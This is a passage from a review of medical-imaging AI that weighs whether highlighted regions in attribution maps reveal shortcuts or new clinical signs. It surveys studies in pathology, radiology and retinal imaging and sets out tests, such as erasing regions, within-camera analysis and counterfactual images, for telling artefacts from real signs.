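Some recent papers base their claim that a model uses a shortcut mainly on a map that highlights areas outside the lesion. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a vision transformer that classified breast ultrasound images reliably. Its highest relevance scores often fell outside the lesion that experts had outlined, while those of an older type of network tended to fall on it. They describe this as the transformer's failure to base its decision on the right part of the image.

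Bai and colleagues' relevance map measures how closely each patch's features resemble the summary that the transformer uses for its diagnosis. A patch can resemble the summary without having influenced it. The researchers cite work on everyday photographs in which transformers stored information about the whole picture in unrelated patches. A highlighted background patch might therefore contain information about the lesion that the transformer had moved there.

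Some breast cancers block the ultrasound and cast a dark shadow behind them, outside the outline of the lesion. Radiologists use this shadow as a sign of malignancy, but a model that used it would look wrong by this measure. It would be better to run the model again with either the background or the lesion covered.

The dust in Messidor-2 is a stronger case than the 2019 guess about the notch, although it was also found through maps. Araújo and colleagues had a reference diagnosis, a mark that recurred in different eyes and a network whose map directly determined its grade. The guess about the notch has no comparable evidence behind it.

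### Why the published cases do not give the share of flaws

Researchers mostly publish the cues they can name, so these cases are not good evidence that a rejected highlight is nearly always a flaw. Anyone can recognise ink, a drain or a printed word and explain why a model should not use it. A highlight on an ordinary-looking patch of retina is much harder to explain, so it is less likely to be published, whether it comes from an artefact or a real sign.

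An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the rejected highlights include 300 artifacts and 100 undescribed signs of disease. If researchers identify and publish half of the artifacts but only one in 20 of the signs, they will publish 150 artifacts and five signs. Artifacts would then make up about 97% of the published cases, compared with 75% of the original 400.

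The published list also misses many artefacts, including tints and blurs too slight to stand out on a map. Researchers often start looking for a problem when a model does worse at a new hospital, but some misleading cues are the same everywhere. Doctors at most hospitals order portable X-rays for patients too sick to get up. A model that relied on whether an X-ray was portable would probably keep much of its accuracy at a new hospital, as *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* points out, and nothing would prompt anyone to investigate.

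Repeated studies of familiar cues also distort estimates of how often unexpected cues are artefacts. Once researchers knew about chest drains, pneumothorax became a convenient test for methods that detect or remove shortcuts. Each new paper that uses it adds another report of a known artefact. A fair estimate would need a random sample of highlights that doctors had rejected, chosen before anyone knew their causes, with the unexplained ones included in the total.

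## When have models found signs that clinicians did not use?

To show that a model detects signs doctors miss, researchers have to check its predictions against something other than doctors' opinions of the same images. A network trained on doctors' retinopathy grades can learn new signs that accompany the known lesions, but it scores highest against those grades by reproducing them, including any mistakes.

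Suppose pathologists examine tumours from 100 patients, 20 of whom will die within five years. They call 20 patients high-risk, and 10 of those die. A model also calls 20 patients high-risk: the same 10 who die, five others who die but whom the pathologists called low-risk, and five survivors whom the pathologists also called low-risk. If the pathologists' opinions are the standard, the model is wrong about 20 of the 100 patients, even though it identifies 15 of the 20 who die and the pathologists identify 10.

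Survival, a blood test, a later heart attack or a patient's own report of pain can serve as an independent label, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the image. These labels are imperfect, since survival depends on treatment as well as on the tumour, and people who report that they don't have diabetes may have it without knowing. A model trained on them can also still learn shortcuts. If one hospital treats sicker patients, for example, the model can use the look of that hospital's scans to predict death.

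After a model makes a successful prediction, researchers still have to identify the feature behind it, find the same association in new patients, and show that people can recognise the feature.

### The tissue around breast tumours

Pathologists grade breast cancer by looking at thin, stained slices of the tumour under a microscope. The grade depends on whether the cancer cells still form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei look and how many of them are dividing. Since the 1920s, grading has not taken into account the stroma, the connective tissue around the cancer cells.

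In *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival*, Beck, Sangoi and colleagues (2011) built C-Path, a program that measured 6,642 features of cancer cells and stroma. They used these measurements to predict which of 248 Dutch patients would be alive five years after surgery. Then they refitted the model to many random resamples of the patients and found 11 features whose contribution was reliably different from zero. Eight described the cancer cells and three described the stroma.

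The team tested these features on 286 patients from Vancouver. A model with only the three stromal features separated patients with better and worse survival (P = 0.004, where P is the probability of seeing at least this large a difference by chance), as did a model with only the eight cancer-cell features (P = 0.02). The pathologists' ordinary grades did not (P = 0.29), though many community pathologists had assigned them, which probably made them less consistent. Beck and colleagues concluded that the stromal features were the stronger predictors. The smaller P value suggests this but doesn't establish it.

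C-Path was not a deep network. People had defined all its measurements in advance, so the researchers could look up what each feature meant:

- The most heavily weighted stromal feature was high when the stroma formed large areas separate from the cancer cells, as in a normal breast, and these patients did better. It was low when thin cords of cancer cells ran through the stroma.
- Another feature fell to zero when the stroma contained dark spots such as the nuclei of inflammatory cells. These patients did worse, which agreed with earlier research on inflammation.
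- The last feature measured how much of their border long, thin stromal nuclei shared with round ones. More shared border went with worse survival, and nobody knew why.

Differences between the Dutch and Canadian laboratories cannot explain why the features predicted survival within the Vancouver group, but slide preparation still mattered. The researchers first trained C-Path to tell stroma from cancer cells, using hand-labelled images from both cities, and left the Vancouver patients in those images out of the survival test. When they used only the Dutch images for this step, the model no longer predicted survival reliably in Vancouver. The scores also varied within a tumour. Of 190 Vancouver patients with two samples, only 69% had both in the same risk group.

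Later work supports the general claim about the stroma. In *A population-level computational histologic signature for invasive breast cancer prognosis*, Amgad, Hodge and colleagues (2023) combined 26 tissue features with standard receptor tests to score the prognosis of patients diagnosed at hundreds of American facilities. The density of fibroblasts, the cells that make connective tissue, influenced the score more than any other tissue feature, and variation in the staining of the stroma came third.

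They also built a version without the stromal, immune and spatial features. In the patients used to develop the score, removing these features lowered the hazard ratio for the highest-risk group from 6.59 to 3.97. (A hazard ratio of 2 means that one group dies at twice the rate of another.) The full version also did better in one validation group, but the two versions were about equal in another, which contained more advanced cancers. This is good evidence that the stroma matters, but it does not replicate Beck's three features.

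### Tumour cells beside fat

The most fully investigated case is in colorectal cancer. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, developed a network with slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria. A separate program located the tumour. The network learned from the slides and from when patients died of their cancer, with no labels showing which parts of the tumour mattered. Its AUC for five-year survival was 0.698 in 1,239 other patients from the same years and 0.686 in 738 later patients.

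Nine standard facts about each case, including the patient's age, the tumour's grade and its spread to lymph nodes, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the network's scores. To explain the rest, the researchers used another network to sort small patches of tissue into 200 groups by appearance. The amounts of these kinds of tissue in each patient's slides accounted for 73% to 80% of the variation.

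The riskiest kind of patch showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat, which the researchers named the tumour-adipose feature. The network gave these patches an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 1.03 for patches with tumour inside lymph or blood vessels, a danger sign that pathologists already used. People could see this feature, and its amount alone predicted survival with an AUC of 0.661 in the first test group and 0.682 in the later one. In the later group, that was about as good as the whole network.

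One of the ten groups of patches that together best explained the scores did not look like a biological sign. It consisted of out-of-focus areas, mostly of low-grade tumour, which the network rated as low-risk. That rating may be due to the low-grade tumour or to the blur. The association between these patches and the scores was statistically significant in the first test group but not in the later one.

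The fat pattern could also be an artefact, though not of differences between hospitals, since all the slides came from one institute and the team scanned them on one type of scanner. The stain on old slides may fade, and the first group of cases ran from 1984 to 2007, so a network might have guessed a slide's decade and with it the treatment of the time. But the AUC barely changed in the later group, which covered only six years.

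A more serious possibility was that the pattern only reflected how deep the tumour had grown, which pathologists already record for staging. A tumour that grows through the bowel wall reaches the fat outside it. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore looked only at tumours in the same depth category, T3, and the pattern still predicted survival. They could not fully control for differences in treatment.

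### Pathologists learn the pattern

Five people, two of them pathologists, practised recognising the pattern and then judged 200 patches. They were right 87.0% to 95.5% of the time. People could therefore recognise the pattern in a small square of tissue, but a pathologist has to search whole slides.

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), tested that at a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied examples from Graz and practised on local cases. They then examined slides from 258 patients under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and recorded whether the pattern was absent, in one place, in several places or widespread.

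The main planned analysis compared patients in whom the pattern was widespread or appeared in several places with all other patients. The first group had a higher rate of death from any cause, with a hazard ratio of 1.55 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.25) after adjustment for stage. For death from the cancer itself, the hazard ratio was 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62), which was not statistically significant. Only 36 patients had died of the cancer, so there was little data for this comparison.

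A second analysis compared each extent of the pattern with its absence:

| Extent of the pattern | Patients | Hazard ratio, any death | Hazard ratio, cancer death |
|---|---|---|---|
| One place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The results look more like a threshold than the quantity-dependent association L'Imperio and colleagues describe, because only widespread cases did worse. However, the intervals for the smaller groups are too wide to rule out some added risk.

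The two pathologists initially agreed on 72% of cases across the four categories, and on 90% when they only separated widespread cases from the rest. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.69 for that distinction. Reported kappas for tumour in lymph or blood vessels, an established sign, are 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary stained slides.

This study addresses the worry about artefacts better than any map could. The pathologists worked in another country, on new patients, and without a scanner or a network, so a quirk of the scanning in Graz cannot explain their result. However, the study was small, and both pathologists co-wrote the paper. Google, whose researchers had helped develop the original network, also took part in the design and analysis, but its staff did not have access to the complete data.

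### Pathologists had seen it too

A group in Augsburg, Germany, had meanwhile described a very similar sign without using a network, and called it SARIFA ("stroma areactive invasion front areas"). A tumour has it if at least one tumour gland, or a group of at least five tumour cells, touches fat at the tumour's advancing edge, with no stroma or inflammation in between.

Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues compared the two signs in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024). Of the 175 patches that Wulczyn and colleagues had published as examples of the tumour-adipose feature, 67% met the Augsburg definition, including all 25 of the most typical ones. None of the 125 published counterexamples did. Most of the examples that did not meet it had tumour close to fat but with some tissue in between.

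The comparison also suggested that direct contact is the important part. Among 138 patients without direct contact, about a third still had the looser pattern the network had found, but it was not significantly associated with their survival. Only about 45 patients were in this group, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Studies of other patients have since also linked direct contact between tumour and fat cells to worse outcomes. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA) predicts adverse outcome* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) pooled published results that had adjusted for other risk factors. Across 5,932 patients in seven groups, those with direct contact died of their cancer at 1.77 times the rate of those without it (95% confidence interval 1.55 to 2.01). Reitsam was first or joint first author of three of the six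 pooled studies, but a Finnish team independently found the association in 1,876 patients. The analysis included too few studies to check whether negative results had gone unpublished.

This evidence supports the pathologists' stricter sign, and it supports the network's looser one only as far as the two overlap. Krogue and colleagues found a related pattern in a different prediction task. Their paper, *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, reports machine-learned features that predicted spread to the lymph nodes, including in patients from another institution. One feature showed mostly fat and inflammatory cells with occasional tumour cells, but only 11 of the 35 sample patches that the Augsburg group reviewed showed direct contact.

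Researchers already had some reason to suspect the sign that the network found. According to *Recent advances of pathomics in colorectal cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, Kather and colleagues had linked fat on colorectal slides to poor survival, using a network to sort the tissue into types. The Augsburg pathologists described direct contact at about the same time as Wulczyn and colleagues published their feature. Together, these two findings make the sign more credible, because a person at a microscope and a network trained on scans are unlikely to be misled by the same artefact.

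### Pain that the X-ray grade misses

Doctors use the Kellgren-Lawrence grade to rate the severity of knee arthritis on an X-ray. Patients on low incomes report more pain than others with the same grade (Stanford HAI, 2021), and so do Black patients. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the grade does not measure.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested the second explanation by training a network to predict the pain patients reported instead of the grade a doctor would give (*An Algorithmic Approach to Reducing Unexplained Pain Disparities in Underserved Populations*, 2021).

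Before any adjustment, the average pain scores of Black patients and other patients differed by 10.6 points, according to the commentary *Summary of the Investigation*. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of this gap (about one point), and the network's predictions for 43% (about 4.6 points). Pierson and colleagues concluded that much of the unexplained pain comes from something in the knee that the standard grade does not measure.

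A smaller gap is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A network that could identify only a patient's race from an X-ray could account for the whole gap, without detecting any damage, by predicting 10.6 more points of pain for Black patients. A better check is whether the predictions track pain among patients of the same race, because that network would fail it.

The clinic is another possible confounder. The X-rays came from the American arthritis study that Hill, Koback and Schilling later used to predict who avoids beer and refried beans, and networks can identify which of the study's clinics took an X-ray. If patients at some clinics report more pain, the prediction could be partly based on which clinic took the X-ray.

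The 43% also doesn't identify a sign that radiologists could look for to grade knees better. The study makes a good case for choosing a label that reflects what the patient feels, and it suggests where a new sign might be, but it doesn't identify what that sign is.

### What a retina shows about its owner

In 2018, Poplin and colleagues at Google and Verily showed that a network could estimate several facts about a patient from a fundus photograph. They trained it on data from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups. Its age estimates were off by an average of 3.26 years in the group where it did better. It identified sex with an AUC of 0.97 and smoking with an AUC of 0.71, and it predicted later heart attacks, strokes and similar events with an AUC of 0.70.

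The network's prediction of sex surprised ophthalmologists, who could not tell a man's retina from a woman's. Differences between cameras can't easily explain it either, since men and women mostly attend the same clinics. The prediction of heart attacks is weaker evidence of an undiscovered sign. Age, sex, smoking and blood pressure all affect the risk, and the network could estimate each of them from the photograph, so it may not have detected anything further about the heart or its vessels.

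The researchers' maps for these predictions highlighted anatomical structures such as the blood vessels and the optic disc. Every retina has both, so the maps didn't show how a man's vessels differ from a woman's.

Delavari and colleagues studied that question in 2023. They trained their own network to classify sex, examined its maps, and listed 14 measurable ways in which male and female retinas might differ, such as the total length of the vessels. They tested all 14 in a separate set of photographs and found significant differences in nine. When they tested those nine in another set, five were confirmed. In men, the vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

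Finally, they taught these differences to ophthalmologists, who had been guessing at chance level before the training and did significantly better after it.

The researchers used the maps only as a source of ideas, so the repeated tests make the five differences credible whether or not the maps were faithful. But the tests do not show that the network relied on those differences. It could have identified sex from something else, while the maps highlighted vessels that also happened to differ. That possibility hardly matters to someone looking for a new sign, but it is the main question for someone auditing the network.

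Doctors don't need a retinal photograph to learn a patient's sex, so the study is valuable for its method. Sex was a convenient choice because the label is almost always correct. A disease label would be less reliable, and the disease could be linked to the clinic or the camera in ways that sex is not.

### Diabetes before any visible damage

This is much harder with a disease, as Rom, Aviv and colleagues (2023) show in *Diabetes Detection from Diabetic Retinopathy-Absent Images Using Deep Learning Methodology*. They trained a network to recognise diabetes from EyePACS photographs in which ophthalmologists had found no diabetic eye disease. The labels came from patients' own reports of whether they had diabetes. The network's AUC was 0.83 for single photographs and 0.86 for patients.

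If this result is right, diabetes changes the retina in ways that doctors do not recognise. The network also did better the longer patients had had diabetes, which is what one would expect if it detected the effects of the disease. But its performance depended heavily on the camera:

| Camera | Photographs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Centervue DRS | 1,728 | 0.88 |
| Canon CR2 | 6,540 | 0.84 |
| Topcon NW400 | 592 | 0.58 |
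| Crystalvue | 498 | 0.51 |

The researchers had matched the numbers of patients with and without diabetes for each camera type, so the network could not succeed just by recognising the camera. The make of camera also cannot explain the AUC of 0.84 among Canon photographs, since they all share it. Differences between clinics could still explain the result, because two clinics may use the same camera but see different patients. EyePACS screens people with diabetes, and only about 8% of the photographs came from people without it, who may have visited the clinics for unusual reasons.

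Rom and colleagues attribute the failures on the other two cameras to the uneven mix of cameras in the training data. This is plausible because a network may need examples of each camera's colours before it can find a faint sign. But a network that relied on something about the Canon and Centervue clinics would fail in the same way.

Lesions that the graders missed could also account for part of the AUC of 0.83. In the study by Krause and colleagues, retina specialists found retinopathy in about 5% of the photographs that most of them had earlier called healthy. Some of Rom's supposedly undamaged eyes probably contained missed microaneurysms too. Missed lesions should become more common the longer a patient has had diabetes, so they could produce the same improvement with duration as an unknown sign would. But if they are as rare as in Krause's photographs, they are unlikely to explain the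 whole AUC.

The study is a preprint, and three of its five authors worked for AEYE Health, a company that develops retinal screening software. The researchers tested the network only on patients from EyePACS and did not name a feature that anyone could look for. They assume the network mainly detects subtle changes in the blood vessels, but they report no vessel measurements.

### How far each case got

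The table puts the cases in order, starting with the one that researchers have taken furthest.

| Case | Named feature? | Found again in new patients? | Can people use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tumour beside fat | Yes | Yes, in another country; several groups confirmed a stricter version | Two pathologists scored it on whole slides |
| Sex differences in the retina | Yes, five | Yes, in a further set of photographs | Ophthalmologists improved with training, but it is not a disease |
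| Stroma around breast tumours | Yes, three | Yes, in one further group; later work supports the stroma in general | Not shown; a program measured it |
| Knee pain | No | The prediction only | No |
| Heart disease risk from the retina | No, beyond known risk factors | The prediction only | No |
| Diabetes without visible retinopathy | No | Not outside EyePACS | No |

The order of the top two is debatable. Delavari and colleagues had a cleaner sequence of tests, but the colorectal sign concerns survival, and the evidence for it comes from many more patients. Even that sign has not yet proved useful in treatment. All the studies that Reitsam and colleagues pooled in 2026 were retrospective. In a separate Dutch study that they describe, patients with direct contact between tumour and fat seemed to benefit more from chemotherapy after surgery than other patients did, but the difference was not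 statistically significant.

Only the study of sex differences began with highlights on attribution maps, and none of these discoveries began with a doctor rejecting a highlighted region. Beck and colleagues started from thousands of defined measurements, and Wulczyn and colleagues started from groups of similar-looking patches. A map of a single colorectal slide might have highlighted the same spots beside the fat, and a pathologist might well have dismissed them. The researchers noticed what the spots had in common because they compared patches from more than a thousand patients.

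## Which tests can tell an artefact from a new sign?

To interpret a highlight that doctors reject, researchers have to find out whether the model uses the region, whether the region predicts the disease, and whether the disease causes what is visible there. No single test can establish all three. The easiest tests need only the model and some photographs, but the most informative ones need new patients.

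The table lists what each test should show under four readings of a highlight. The last column can apply to a patch of retina but not to the notch, which the camera makes. "Open" means the reading doesn't determine the result, since a misleading map may happen to mark a region that predicts the disease.

| Test | Misleading map | Shortcut through the camera | Suppressor | Real sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
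| Make the map with another method | Highlight may disappear | Highlight should remain | Remains with most methods | Highlight should remain |
| Erase the region, or paste it into other images | Little change in score | Score changes | Score changes | Score changes |
| Predict the disease from the region alone | Open | Better than chance | Chance | Better than chance |
| Do the same within one camera | Open | Chance | Chance | Better than chance |
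| Photograph the same eyes with two cameras | No difference due to the region | Scores differ | Scores stay similar | Scores stay similar if both cameras show the sign |
| Measure the feature and relate it to an outcome, adjusting for camera, clinic and age | Open | Association disappears | No association | Association remains |
| Repeat in new patients | Open | Association weakens or reverses | No association | Association remains |

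### Changing the notch and watching the score

A developer could begin by mapping the photograph again with a different method. If the notch stands out in only one map, that map's method may have produced the highlight. Agreement between maps is weaker evidence than it seems, because Clark and colleagues found that several methods highlighted a watermark whether or not it had helped the network.

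Editing the photographs tests the network more directly. The developer paints black border over the notch in some photographs, pastes a notch into others that lack one, and records how the network's scores change. If the network associates the notch with disease, erasing it should lower the scores and pasting it should raise them. Repeating this on several hundred photographs of each grade would show how large the effect is and how many diagnoses it changes.

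However, the edited photographs may be unlike anything in the training data. If one camera leaves a notch on every picture and also tints it yellow, the network has never been trained on a yellow picture without a notch, and the unfamiliar combination alone might shift its score. To help measure this effect, the developer could make a control edit, such as painting over an equally large piece of the rim elsewhere or pasting in a mark of the same size and brightness but a different shape. If erasing the notch lowers the average score by 0.08 and the control edit lowers it by 0.07, only about 0.01 of the drop is specific to the notch.

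Erasing a region cannot show whether the model uses it as a shortcut or as a suppressor. Blacking out the rim patch in the earlier exudate example raises the diseased eye's score from 1 to 3 and the healthy eye's from 0 to 2, even though the patch carries no information about disease. Brightening the whole photograph leaves both scores unchanged, so a developer can check for this kind of suppressor by making both edits.

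### Counterfactual images

A notch can be replaced with plain black border, but a patch of retina has no such obvious replacement. Painting over a vessel produces an image unlike any real photograph of an eye. Counterfactual images offer a way around this, because a program searches for a change that moves the score while trying to keep the picture realistic. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, contrasts attribution, which shows what most affected a prediction, with counterfactuals, which show how the image could have differed to produce a different prediction.

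Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues, in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, made such images for a retinopathy model. Starting from a photograph *x*₀, their program looks for the image

$$\tilde{x}=\arg\max_{x\,\in\,B(x_0,\varepsilon)\,\cap\,M}\ \log p(k\mid x)$$

Here *k* is the chosen diagnosis, *p* is the model's probability for it, and *B* contains all images that differ from the original by no more than ε. The mask *M* limits the changes to the region of the eye. When the target was a healthy eye, the program smoothed out lesions or covered them with artificial vessels. When the target was disease, it added lesions.

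One of the researchers' photographs had an artefact around the optic nerve, and the program left it unchanged while removing the lesions. They concluded that the model had correctly treated the artefact as irrelevant. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a limited search makes the most effective changes first and may stop before it reaches a cue with a smaller effect. The method could not have shown whether the model relied on a notch in the black border, because the researchers had cropped the photographs tightly and the mask prevented changes there.

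The images also come from an unusual model. The ordinary network's counterfactuals had little relation to the diseased areas, so Boreiko and colleagues averaged its output with that of a second network, which they had trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the image. The combined model was about as accurate as the ordinary network (89.7% against 89.5%), but it may rely on different cues.

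### Asking a panel what the changes mean

In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) also had people interpret the changes. They trained an image generator to reproduce photographs while preserving a classifier's output. A program then adjusted the generator's settings one at a time and selected those that often changed the classifier's output by more than 0.15. Each setting controlled one visible attribute, so the researchers could show the same picture with, for example, wider or narrower veins.

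A panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists reviewed the attributes for eight prediction tasks. The table gives some of its interpretations.

| Prediction | Attribute linked to it | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking, from the retina | Wider veins | Known association |
| Cataract, from the outer eye | Spokes reaching into the lens | Known sign |
| Low haemoglobin, from the outer eye | Thicker eyeliner | Probable confounding by sex and age |
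| Abnormal chest X-ray | Exposure of the image | Possibly portable X-rays of sicker patients |
| High blood sugar, from the outer eye | Paler eyelid margins | Possible new sign, through disease of the eyelid's oil glands |
| Male sex, from the retina | More visible vessels beneath the retina | Unexplained, and the opposite of earlier findings |

An attribution map might have highlighted the eyelid in both the eyeliner and pale-margin cases. The generated pictures showed what had changed there, so the panel could treat the two cases differently. Including social scientists also helped, because an ophthalmologist might not consider who wears eyeliner.

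The panel's interpretations are still hypotheses, and it formed some of them after seeing a surprising result. For example, a thick pale ring around the cornea is more common in older people, and blood sugar tends to rise with age, yet a thicker ring made the model less likely to predict high blood sugar. The panel suggested that the screening programme had referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older people who remained were healthier. This is plausible, and records of who left the programme could test it, but the panel might have explained the opposite result just as plausibly.

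The evidence for the possible new sign is thin. Lang and colleagues meant to study classifiers with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more, to ensure that each had learned something relevant. Four of the eight classifiers fell below that, and the eyelid hypothesis came from the weakest, with an AUC of 0.702. The experts could not explain some attributes. Boreiko and colleagues add that what a generator has learned about normal images may hide a classifier's flaws, so they did not use one.

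DeGrave and colleagues similarly used generated images to audit skin-lesion classifiers, and physicians described what had changed in the images. The classifiers used pigment patterns inside the lesion, as dermatologists do, but also the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

### Stating the explanation before testing it

Writing down a prediction in advance guards against explanations that fit any result. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (Schirris, Marcus and colleagues, 2025) argues that a heat map is only a measurement. It defines an explanation as a description in words that predicts the model's output on other images, so testing the explanation on those images can show that it is wrong.

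They tried this on a network that scores the risk of colorectal cancer from microscope slides. According to the explanation they drew from earlier analyses, aggressive tumour and tumour growing into fat should raise the score, while well-formed glands and organised immune cells should lower it. They tested each part by moving a small window across the slide until it included that feature, and tracking the score.

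As predicted, the score rose when the window took in fat. In one example it went from 6 to 11 as the window took in fat cells mingled with tumour, and results elsewhere were highly consistent. Healthy glands often raised the score, which contradicted the explanation. Immune cells raised it in the example shown but went with low scores in many other places. This test uses real tissue, so it avoids the unfamiliar pictures that erasing can create. But moving the window to include something on one side also removes something on the other, and the researchers chose the locations themselves.

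They also had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, describe 132 patches of tissue and use a written explanation to predict whether the network would score each one high or low. A short explanation, that tumour raises the score and immune cells lower it, gave an AUC of 0.62, and reversing it gave 0.38. The detailed explanation also gave 0.62, and an irrelevant one about cows and camels gave 0.55. The test could therefore detect a reversed explanation, but it could not show that the extra detail helped.

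A developer could also test the notch by writing down what each explanation predicts before editing any photographs. If the network associates the notch with sick patients, pasting one in should raise the score whether the photograph is upright or inverted. If the network uses the notch only to work out the orientation, pasting one into inverted photographs should make some scores too high and others too low, while pasting one into upright photographs should have little effect. The results could show that the 2019 guess was wrong.

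### Does the notch predict disease within one camera?

Counting the notched photographs in each grade can show whether the notch predicts retinopathy, without a neural network. Equipment records allow the same check. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit that combines several methods for detecting shortcuts, cites earlier work in which the model of scanner strongly predicted which patients had a hip fracture label.

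The researchers could train a new network on only the patch of retina that nobody can describe. An AUC near 0.5 would suggest a misleading map or a suppressor, but the patch could also be informative only in combination with the rest of the eye. An AUC well above 0.5 could reflect either a shortcut or a real sign, because even a small patch carries the camera's tint. Training a second network on a patch from elsewhere in the picture would show how much of the AUC comes from traces, like tint, that are present throughout the picture.

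Repeating the test within each camera removes much of this ambiguity. The AUC compares every diseased photograph with every healthy one, and in the invented data from earlier, with cameras A and B, most of those comparisons cross from one camera to the other:

| Diseased photograph from | Healthy photograph from | Share of comparisons | Effect of the notch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 50% | Correct |
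| B | A | 8% | Wrong |
| The same camera | The same camera | 41% | None |

A rule based only on the notch gets the first 50% right and half of the last 41% by guessing, for the AUC of 0.71. Within one camera, only the comparisons in the last row remain. If a patch of retina still predicts disease in those comparisons, the choice of camera cannot be the reason. Clinics that use the same camera may see different patients, as in the study by Rom and colleagues, so the researchers should also repeat the test within each clinic.

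The full network can use the notch without changing its AUC within one camera. If the notch adds the same amount to every score from camera A, the order of those scores stays the same, and so does the AUC within that camera. The network may still classify many healthy patients as diseased, which comparing the false-alarm rates of the two cameras would reveal.

### Varying how much a network encodes

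Erasing the notch leaves the camera's other traces in the image. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test that works on a trait as a whole, without locating it in the image. Its main example is age in networks that detect effusion, fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays.

In one study, researchers gave each network a second task, estimating the patient's age. By changing how strongly and in which direction that task influenced training, they could make the network's internal features carry more or less information about age. They trained 125 networks at 25 settings, then measured how accurately age could be recovered from the features and how much error rates differed between younger and older patients. If the network uses age as a shortcut, the gap in error rates should shrink as information about age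 is removed.

In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average, and the error in estimating age was weakly correlated with the gap (rank correlation −0.22). When the researchers selected training data with an age difference of 11 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages, they found no significant relationship.

The amount of age information in a network alone was a poor guide to whether the network used age as a shortcut. Among networks from which age was about equally easy to recover, error rates differed by about 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the skewed data.

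Brown and colleagues also tested a skin classifier on acne, where patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest. The classifier encoded age and performed worse on older patients, but changing how much age information it encoded had no significant effect on this performance gap (*p* = 0.07). They suggest that acne may look different in older people or that the labels may be less accurate. A small shortcut remains possible because the *p*-value is close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

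For the notch, the additional task would be to identify the camera, and the outcome would be the gap in false alarms between cameras. The test could show that the network uses the camera as a shortcut, but not that it recognises the camera by the notch. The researchers would need to know which camera took each photograph.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, try to locate the shortcut. Their method, OSCAR, compares the maps of three networks: the suspect diagnostic network, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected trait. A program divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution in each map, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. It then measures the correlation between the suspect network's ranking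 and the trait network's ranking, after removing from both what the balanced network's ranking can explain.

The researchers tested this on effusion and sex, using training data in which 9,950 of 10,000 X-rays showed either a woman with effusion or a man without it. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the picture. It fell towards zero as they added more exceptions to the pattern. By contrast, the AUC for recovering sex from one network's features fell only from 0.924 with the most skewed data to 0.909 with balanced data.

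OSCAR partly addresses the objection that maps highlight anything conspicuous. A notch that stands out in every map would also rank high for the balanced network, so the calculation would discount it. But the method assumes that the same region shows the same part of the body in every picture. Left and right eyes would therefore need aligning, and notches may not all sit in the same place. The method also measures only whether two networks' maps highlight the same regions. In a patch with both a haemorrhage and a camera tint, the diagnostic network could be using the haemorrhage while the camera network uses the tint.

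Retraining provides a more direct check. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, found that reliance on shortcuts depended on how strongly the confounder and the diagnosis were linked in the training data. Their most robust models came from rebalancing the data and training the network to keep information about the confounder separate from information about the diagnosis. A developer could balance the number of images from each camera within each retinopathy grade, retrain the network several times from different random starting points, and repeat the erasing test. If erasing the notch then had much less effect, the original mix of cameras would be the likely cause of the network's reliance on it.

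### Photographing the same eyes with two cameras

All of these tests use photographs taken with one camera per patient. Photographing the same eye with two cameras on the same day removes differences between patients, so any difference in score must come from the photographs or the way staff took them.

*Cross-camera Performance of Deep Learning Algorithms to Diagnose Common Ophthalmic Diseases* (He, Bulloch and colleagues, 2023) compared networks' results on 906 pairs of photographs from 504 recruited patients, taken with a desktop Topcon camera and a portable Optain one. A network for referable retinopathy had a sensitivity of about 97.7% and a specificity of about 97.9% on both cameras. Its results on the two agreed well, with a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was much lower for the networks that detect macular degeneration (0.41) and glaucoma (0.32).

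Two cameras can be equally accurate and still give different results for the same eye. If switching cameras turns ten negative results positive and ten positive results negative, the totals stay the same. He and colleagues' test for a difference between the cameras compares the number of changes in each direction, so it would find no difference here. To look for an effect of the notch, researchers should compare the two scores for each eye.

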